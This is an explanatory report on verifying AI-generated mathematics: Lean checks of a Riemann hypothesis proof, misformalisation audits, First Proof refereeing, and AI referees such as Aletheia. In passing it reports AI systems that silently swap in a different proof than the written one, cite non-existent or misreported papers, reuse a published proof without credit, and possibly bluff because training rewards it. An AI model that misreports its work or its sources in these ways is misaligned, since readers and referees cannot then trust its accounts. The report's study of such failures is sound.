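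| Is the proof valid? | Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Is the proof valid? | Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Is the proof valid? | Run lean4lean on every file | Accepted; finished at about 21:55 |

Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official copies and found them identical, which ruled out a hidden change to the definition of the hypothesis.

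Some runs needed a second attempt. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean stopped without a verdict because they did not support one of the data types in the proof, and Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. These first attempts were incomplete verifications, in the terms of the previous section. The official kernel was still checking the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, when Sutherland last updated the list that evening.

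Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude had written both the proof and con-leche, so Sutherland's checks alone would warrant caution. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. By then the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the proof. Two separate programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

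### When nobody has checked the definitions

Few research theorems are as easy to state in Lean as the Riemann hypothesis. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* examines 207 papers published since 2020 and judges that only 40 have main theorems that can be stated directly with definitions already in Mathlib. For another 30, writing the missing definitions would be a major research project.

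The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. This theorem says that the building blocks of all finite groups fall into several infinite families, apart from 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. Buzzard found that the file with the formal statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

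Buzzard thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes, because if a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and the proof would still work. Someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out. A conjecture has no proof to provide such evidence, and its formal statement can also depend on a lot of code. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

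Misformalisations are common even where people take care. In the Annals dataset, 11 of the 50 statements were faulty. The AI models that found them were told to test special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof, since a hard theorem that turns out to be easy to prove or disprove has probably been misstated. By October 2026, Formal Conjectures, a public collection mainly of open problems, had 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections of misformalisations. That is about one for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several. Both figures come from projects that looked hard for errors, and the rate in unaudited code could be higher.

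In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The project relied mainly on AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful, but these checks did not prevent errors. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader of that book could not find a single accurate formalisation.

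Several tools reduce how much people need to read. One is Lean Compass, part of Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas, which traces everything that a theorem's formal statement depends on. It follows references in statements and in the bodies of definitions, because these can change what the theorem means. It ignores references that occur only in proofs, because the kernel checks those. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced the number of items to review from 227 to 14. The reduction averaged 94 to 99% in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted items and did not measure reading time, and their method assumes that Mathlib's definitions are right.

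Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, automate the comparison between a written theorem and its formal statement. A language model divides the written theorem into objects, hypotheses and conclusions before their system, Fyan, is given any Lean code. The model then pairs each of these with part of the formal statement. An ordinary program grades the pairs and gives the whole statement the lowest of these grades, so that good matches cannot make up for a bad one. If the written theorem assumes both x > 0 and x < 1 and the formal statement assumes only x > 0, then x < 1 has no match and the program reports an omission.

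Zhao and colleagues tested this on 300 formal statements, of which 206 did not match their sources. Fyan caught 78% of the mismatches, while the same model caught 64% when simply asked for a verdict. Measured against the benchmark's original labels, Fyan also raised 39 false alarms, compared with 8 for the simpler method. Zhao and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because each one leads to one more attempt at translation, whereas later theorems may build on a mismatch that nobody noticed. The human labels were also unreliable. Of the 150 statements that experts had originally marked as consistent, 56 failed a second review against a single standard. Since Fyan still missed more than a fifth of the mismatches, a reader can use it to decide where to look first but still has to check the statements it passes.

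### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A correct formal statement with a valid proof establishes the theorem. It does not establish that the argument in an accompanying paper is sound, because the formal proof may use a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the cubic polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The right one is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is non-negative for x ≥ −1 because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative there either. The model used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have been mistaken.

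Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can become infinite in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and spent another 17 hours formalising and checking it. OpenAI describes the Lean code in its repository as a formalisation of the results in its paper.

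One difference is in a lemma that bounds the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F, where N is a particular combination of first derivatives. F is a function on a two-dimensional torus, which means it repeats in both directions. In the paper, bounding m derivatives of φ requires m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest results in the Lean code require m + 5.

The paper's count comes from splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. The result is

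|k|^−(m+4) × |k| × |k|^m = |k|^−3,

and the sum of these terms over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite. The Lean proof instead applies a general lemma that uses four derivatives beyond the m + 1 it needs to control, which makes m + 5. Its estimate is weaker because it demands more of F. It was still strong enough for the final theorem, and the short calculation above gives no reason to doubt the paper's version. But Lean has not checked the paper's version, and someone who wanted to use that lemma elsewhere could not cite the Lean code as proof of it.

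The paper and the Lean version also differ in an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also uses the size of that difference's gradient, and it derives its bound differently. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that either argument is wrong.

These mismatches follow from how autoformalisation usually works. The AI system has a formal statement, and a written proof as a guide, and it revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the code follows the written reasoning. If the written proof contains an error that the system cannot repair, the system can succeed only by finding another proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to compare the translation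 with the written proof.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also departs from its sources. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare selected parts of the published papers with the Lean code and a second agent challenge its findings. The code follows the broad strategy of the classical proof, but it often proves only the special case needed for the final theorem. It also defines some terms differently. For example, one definition of a modular elliptic curve in the literature uses a geometric map onto the curve, whereas the code's definition uses matching sequences of numbers. The audit found no formal proof connecting the two definitions, and no mathematical error in either the papers or the code.

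Readers can ignore these differences if they only want to know whether a theorem is true. If they plan to rely on a particular lemma, they can write it as its own challenge file and run comparator on it. This difficulty did not arise with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no written proof to compare it with.

### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example starts with a computer-generated list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and k further variables. For the polynomial in position e on the list, an imaginary textbook defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which

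p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r_e exists only if n_e does. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no n qualifies and n_e does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes n_e equal to 0 and r_e equal to 1, and Lean accepts the identity. A faithful translator would have to report that the text describes a number that does not exist.

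The theorem states that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether n_e exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem (an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop). The proof uses the fact that polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of programs, which is familiar from work on Hilbert's tenth problem. Deciding whether n_e exists is then at least as hard as deciding whether there is an input on which a given program runs forever, and no algorithm can do that even with the oracle. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem in a standard hierarchy of difficulty that an algorithm can solve by taking a finite number of limits.

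The theorem rules out a translator that always returns either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists, but it leaves room for one that sometimes answers that it cannot tell. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a trustworthy translator would have to admit such cases. Human translators who follow any fixed method face the same limit. The theorem gives little indication of how often this problem arises in ordinary papers. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and a translator can require a formal version of that proof. If the paper has no such proof, the translator has found a gap that a referee would want to know about.

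The theorem also does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because the procedure accepted any proof that compiled. Cases such as Meta's textbooks are stronger evidence that translations go wrong in practice. But the example does suggest that when a formal statement refers to a smallest element, a limit or an inverse, the reviewer should ask for a formal proof that it exists, because Lean may supply a default value when it does not.

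### Where formal checking stops

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that formal proof makes oversight scalable because the kernel checks the long argument and a person has to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. For example, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day to certify, and the statement takes a minute to read. But how much work this saves depends on how many new definitions a person has to check. A theorem about well-studied objects may need almost none, while a theorem about a new kind of object may need thousands of lines of them. Miranda concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

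The kernel also cannot check assumptions about the world. Yanahama and Sannai mention a formalisation that exposed an error in a widely cited theoretical physics paper, so the method can be useful outside pure mathematics. Formalisation can show that a conclusion follows from a model's equations, but not that the equations describe a real fluid or particle. Nor can it show that the premises of a formalised philosophical argument are true. People also have to judge whether a theorem is new and whether anyone can learn from a proof too long to read.

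Formal checking cannot verify a result that has no formal proof. More than half of the mathematics papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, and three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error.

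## Refereeing a written proof by hand

A result without a formal proof needs a human reader, who rarely has time to check every line. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives a detailed record of how specialists read AI-generated mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises the referees' reports on 39 solutions. Most of the examples below come from that batch.

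### What a careful referee does

The cheapest check comes before reading the proof at all: try the statement on small and extreme cases. One First Proof problem concerns non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1 and biased coins v₁, …, v_m, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. It asks for which p the inequality

Pr[w₁v₁ + … + w_m v_m ≥ p] ≥ p

holds whatever the weights are. Suppose a paper claims that it holds for every p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the sum reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins come up 1. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The claim is false, so the referee knows that the proof contains an error without having read it.

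Checking extreme cases can be just as quick. One solution to a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes had two inequalities on its first page. A referee multiplied every length by a number c and found that this multiplied the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Neither inequality can hold at every size, because a large enough or small enough c will reverse it.

If the statement passes inspection, the referee looks for the few steps on which the proof depends, because a gap there leaves no proof, while an error in a routine step can often be repaired. In AI-generated work, the length of a passage is a poor guide to its importance. First Proof's referees repeatedly found solutions that treated routine matters in meticulous detail and rushed the hardest point. One solution covered easy material at length, then gave the crucial step only a vague paragraph that appealed to standard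 arguments. A referee with only an afternoon should therefore find the hardest claim in the paper and read its justification first.

That justification is often a citation, and looking it up takes much less time than checking a calculation. One solution to the problem about boxes quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. In at least a dozen of the 39 solutions, referees flagged citations that were wrong or didn't support the claim.

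The referee also has to compare a cited theorem's hypotheses and conclusion with what the proof needs. One solution to a problem about random processes cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning that it may fail on a negligible set of points, but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this mistake, although the property was described in the solution as its key point.

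Reconstructing the hard lemmas takes longest, so it is worth doing only for those the proof depends on. The referee writes down what the step requires and tries to prove it without looking at the paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a gap that this exercise can expose, in Fukui's own sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. One step showed that certain expressions were not perfect squares as polynomials, but the argument needed the stronger condition that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Fukui noticed the gap only when translating the proof into Lean, which required a separate statement of the missing claim, but a referee can write out that statement by hand.

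When a referee cannot reconstruct the proof of a lemma, they should try to disprove the lemma. Referees of the coin problem found an explicit counterexample to a lemma in one solution. In another, they noticed that a lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. The solution had presented the lemma as a known result, but the sources it cited did not contain it. Counterexamples can be quick to find. In their own work, the contributors of a topology problem spent two or three hours trying to prove that a certain space always had a property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

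Experienced mathematicians usually form an opinion before they do any of this. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this first judgment the smell test. It has worked reasonably well because people with poor mathematical intuition tend to write proofs with visible superficial faults. AI models learn to produce text that resembles good proofs, so a polished manuscript is weaker evidence of competence than it used to be. An AI-generated argument can look flawless and still contain an elementary mistake.

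### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody has a reliable error rate for published mathematics, but Fukui's history of refereeing collects some of the evidence. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that he thinks most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Christian Greiffenhagen's interviews with editors of leading journals suggest that they judge a paper's importance first, and that the slower check for correctness never guarantees that the paper is correct. A study by Grear found that published mathematics does not have notably fewer errors than published work in other fields, and that journals rarely publish corrections.

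The most concrete figure comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, which reports that seven of 50 theorems (14%) were false as printed. Most of the seven lacked only a trivial assumption. The audits examined statements, not proofs, so the figure doesn't estimate how many proofs are wrong.

Refereeing works best when strong readers have a reason to persist. In 1993 Nick Katz's questions about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. Few papers get such attention. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was false. He thought such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments. Readers may come to trust an AI model's name on a paper in the same way, and leave its arguments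 unchecked.

### First Proof

First Proof began as an informal experiment in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research, with the answers encrypted, in *First Proof* (2026). Anyone could try them for a week, and the organisers did not grade the attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI first thought one of the attempts was likely to be correct, but changed its assessment after criticism from experts and other mathematicians. The contributors' own proofs in this round were at most five pages long, so the difficulty of checking was not simply a matter of length.

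Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also could not always tell how much of the work people had done. For the second round, they ran the AI systems themselves. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return solutions of up to 12 pages, with no human help. The problems' contributors had proofs of at most eight pages, each of which had been refereed by another expert and had never appeared online.

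Thirty specialists then met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution, without knowing which system had written it. They chose between four grades and gave correctness the most weight. A solution needed minor rather than major revisions, and counted as a pass, if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix the problem without anyone needing to check the correction.

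| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of producing the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (nine solutions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Newer models do better, since GPT-6 Astra alone passed seven in the October round. Some of the 19 rejected solutions were explicitly presented as partial, so they were not false claims of success.

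A solution could pass without being original. Three solutions to a problem posed by Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, followed a proof he had already published. Two reused the proof's labels for geometric objects without citing it, and the organisers say they would have flagged a human submission like that for plagiarism. The referees still passed these solutions because the mathematics was correct.

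The referees could compare each solution with the contributor's proof, which reviewers of a new result cannot do. Some judgements were still difficult. One solution relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether this called for rejection or major revisions, and the editors rejected the solution. The round also had no ground truth for checking the referees' judgements, so if every referee of a solution missed an error, the table would list that solution as a pass.

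### The October 2026 release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 posed the same task on a much larger scale, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Constantin reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have issues.

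OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at the frontier. The 17 retracted or repaired papers make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since four days were too short for specialists to read most of the papers.

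In First Proof, thirty referees working two eight-hour days spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, which gives a rough starting estimate of 12 hours per solution. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days per paper, which is twice as long. Long papers in difficult fields could easily occupy two referees for a week each. The table applies each assumption to the whole release, with a working year of 1,600 hours. The last column leaves out 42% of the papers because 42% of the problems have Lean proofs, and it assumes that the share is the same for papers.

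| Reading time per paper | All 722 papers | About 420 papers without a complete Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 8,700 hours, or 5 working years | 5,000 hours, or 3 working years |
| 24 hours | 17,300 hours, or 11 working years | 10,100 hours, or 6 working years |
| 80 hours | 57,800 hours, or 36 working years | 33,600 hours, or 21 working years |

The profession could supply this many hours once, but finding the right people would be harder, because only a few specialists can judge a given result. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to recruit three referees for each of ten problems. At three referees each, 372 problems would need more than 1,100, and another release could arrive before they finished.

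### How institutions decide what to read

Editors have always decided which papers get attention by judging which are likely to be right. When Fukui submitted the magic-square paper to a number theory journal, the reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always hide a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised formalising the argument in Lean before submitting it anywhere. The prediction was correct, but it was based on the kind of paper and would have been the same for a correct proof. Asking for a formal proof at least gives an unknown author a way to show that an unlikely proof is right.

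STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make submitting papers more demanding. Its programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers, submissions become public under their authors' names, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier years. A video can show that an author understands the argument, but people can also explain wrong arguments fluently, so the papers still need referees.

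Hiring committees have long used publications as evidence of ability. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a call from theory faculty for committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them. If employers adopted this, researchers would have less reason to produce papers that nobody has time to check.

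ProofForum invites people to post AI-generated proofs that nobody has checked. Its founder, the mathematician Trombetti (*ProofForum*, 2026), wants readers to find gaps, repair them, point out earlier work and eventually certify results in public. Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to group theory problems without checking every detail. The site would record who generated each proof, who verified it and who made it readable, so that people could earn credit for checking. It could also stop several groups from paying for the same failed attempt. But public credit only helps if enough specialists want it, and unchecked proofs may arrive faster than readers can check them.

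The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, issued guidelines in September 2026 asking AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. This information would help a referee estimate how selectively a company had reported its results. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs in its October release.

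An interdisciplinary group drew up the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics in June 2026. Its principles include open science and human authorship. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that many mathematicians think AI companies have ignored the declaration's guidelines. Open methods would make referees' work easier, though the declaration does not increase the number of referees.

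### Whether people have to understand a proof

De Toffoli and Duede have a more basic objection to much of this work, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible to people and shareable between them. Readers can in principle go through such a proof themselves, which gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. On this view, the 17 million lines of Lean code behind the Riemann hypothesis do not serve the purpose of a proof.

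In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process in which mathematicians read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They concluded that formal verification could never create the same confidence in computer programs. A year before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said in an interview that a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis would not count as a proof. Cutts (2026) quotes the remark in *AI is turning math into a science* and estimates that reading the 17 million lines would take more than 13 working years.

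Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a milder position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". To know a theorem is true, in Friedman's sense, a mathematician has to study the argument, raise objections and find that they fail.

The main reply is that people can establish correctness first and look for an explanation later. Fukui separates the jobs journals have given referees, which include checking correctness, judging importance and making sure others can follow the argument. A proof checker does only the first. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had written a complete version that people could read. Fukui calls the remaining work an "understanding debt". Mathematicians still need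 to do this work, even though the theorem is not in doubt, because they cannot apply a method to a new problem until someone understands why it works.

Some of that work began at once. Five days after the release, a new version cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000 lines of code. A 265-page guide for human readers followed, but it reduced the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a readable proof.

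Other results can also use the theorem before anyone understands its proof. Andrew Sutherland connected it to formal proofs that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to certain statements about whole numbers. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, concerns σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. It states that

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ

for every n ≥ 1. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.83. The inequality now holds for every n because the Riemann hypothesis does, and a mathematician can use it without knowing anything about the 17 million lines.

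Mathematicians also relied on one another's word long before AI. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read all of it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust work outside their own field, but insist that a person could in principle check it. A person could also check a long Lean proof in principle, if 13 years of reading counts as possible, but they might not learn any mathematical ideas from the Lean files, as they would from the classification proof.

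A proof may be wrong even if some experts find it intelligible. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of numbers satisfying a + b = c, passed refereeing and appeared in a journal in 2021. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already identified what they considered an irreparable gap, and the wider community has not accepted the proof. The two sides disagreed about whether a step in the written proof follows.

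The critics are right that a machine-checked proof can leave out much of what mathematicians want, but this does not make the theorem less certain. Their demand that people be able to follow a proof matters much more when a result has no formal proof. If nobody can follow a written argument, nobody has checked it, and there is no other reason to accept it. The written version of the Riemann proof was far too long to convince anyone without the Lean code.

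Even a proof short enough to read can leave the reader without understanding. Klowden and Tao describe "odorless" proofs, which resemble well-written human proofs and may pass every formal test but give little insight. A reader cannot tell which part of the proof overcomes the main difficulty, or whether the method would work elsewhere. First Proof's referees had a similar experience with two solutions to a problem about lattices. They judged both essentially flawless, but one referee remarked that the first lacked the conceptual basis of the human proof, and a different referee found the second difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated.

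Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, tried to measure part of this difference in 96 of OpenAI's formal projects. Mathematicians usually state an intermediate result because it shortens the work, for example by letting them prove something once and use it several times. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the whole proof longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also achieved 31% of the shortening available from reusing repeated pieces, compared with 73% in Mathlib. These figures measure how economical the proofs are, and a lemma that lengthens a proof can still help a reader understand it. But they fit the referees' complaint that it is hard to see which steps matter.

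A visible strategy also makes mistakes less damaging. Klowden and Tao point out that one misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that someone can probably repair it if the proof has a clear plan for dealing with its main difficulties. A referee should therefore ask the author for a short account of why the argument works. If the author cannot give one, the referee should assume that an error is more likely to invalidate the whole proof.

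## Using AI models to referee written proofs

AI referees could ease the shortage of human readers, since a model can read hundreds of pages in a few hours and then reread them with different instructions. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. If the model reports no mistakes, the proof may be sound, or the model may be unable to detect an error in it.

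### Searching for errors and counterexamples

The simplest method is to give a model the paper and ask it to find mistakes. One can also ask only for a counterexample to the main theorem. A person or a short program can then check any counterexample it gives without trusting the model.

Gehrunger and four colleagues did this on a large scale for MathArena, a project that evaluates AI models on mathematics. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before journals referee it, and search for explicit counterexamples to them. In an "edge" case, the author's intention is clear but the literal statement has a gap. A minor error has a simple repair, and a major error means that a central claim needs reworking.

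| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | 5.9% | 1.5% |

A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity. Gehrunger does not say whether people or a model did this, and describes the major errors as ones the model reported, so the 5.9% is better read as a model's finding than as a rate that experts have confirmed.

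The number of papers in which the model found a major error fell from 39 to 2. At the earlier rate, it would have found one in about eight of the newer papers, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. But over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger allows that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. In that case, some errors remain, and more checks of the same kind will not reveal them. Specialists could distinguish between the two explanations by reading a random sample of the papers in which the model found nothing.

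The search also cannot detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. It helps to run the search on every lemma too, since a proof of a true theorem sometimes relies on a false lemma.

An open-ended search can also find missing arguments. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models". IANS (2026) reports that Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve them before the proof could be accepted.

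A Chinese article, APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), describes gaps in the draft. On page 514, a section heading has nothing under it except a footnote that reads "Include section." Chapter 13, which should derive the hypothesis from the earlier work, is two pages long and includes a theorem with no statement, on which chapter 14 relies. Anyone turning the pages could have noticed these gaps. APPSO credits a reader who used AI tools with finding that the draft proves a formula for finitely many prime numbers but needs it for all of them, and that the argument for extending it is missing. That step is close to equivalent to the hypothesis, so most of the difficulty lay in the part Masullo had not written down.

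According to another Chinese report, 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), Masullo and Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who had been reading the draft for months, already knew that it had scattered gaps. They had planned to spend another year on it. The episode is good evidence that AI referees are fast and can help a reader judge which of many gaps matters most. It is weaker evidence that they can find a hidden error in a finished proof.

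### Generating, verifying and revising

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia has a built-in referee. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three parts that all use the same underlying model. One part writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and a third part revises it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit.

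Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because they noticed that the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing when it saw the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long train of thought lends misleading support to its conclusion.

On 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, and human experts gave these 98.3% of the marks. On PhD-level exercises it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, of which just over 82% were right, so nearly a fifth of the solutions its own verifier had approved were wrong. The verifier was much less reliable on this advanced material than on olympiad problems, and research papers resemble those even less. Feng and colleagues nevertheless report that their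 work with mathematicians was more efficient because Aletheia gave up on some problems, which meant nobody had to read the attempts the verifier had rejected.

They also ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI graders and then human experts checked the answers. Aletheia solved four problems on its own, or fewer than 1%. Most of these had elementary solutions, and Feng and colleagues rate three of the four as having negligible novelty. They left out another solved problem, which Erdős had posed in 1980, because it was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Aletheia's best result was to calculate certain constants in arithmetic geometry. The mathematicians who had defined these constants could not work them out in general. Aletheia did so without human help, using methods from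 a field those mathematicians did not know. These results all date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer models are considerably stronger.

Some of the model's wrong answers had convincing references. Without internet access, it cited papers that do not exist. After training with a search tool, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes misreported their contents. In an answer about the divisors of whole numbers, it attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. This kind of mistake takes longer to catch than an invented paper, because someone has to open the paper and look for the theorem.

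A proof from a cycle like this has already passed the cycle's own verifier, so an outside referee, human or AI, has to check it next.

### Training a verifier and grading its reports

Aletheia's verifier is a general model with special instructions. The company DeepSeek instead trained a model to verify proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They started with 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

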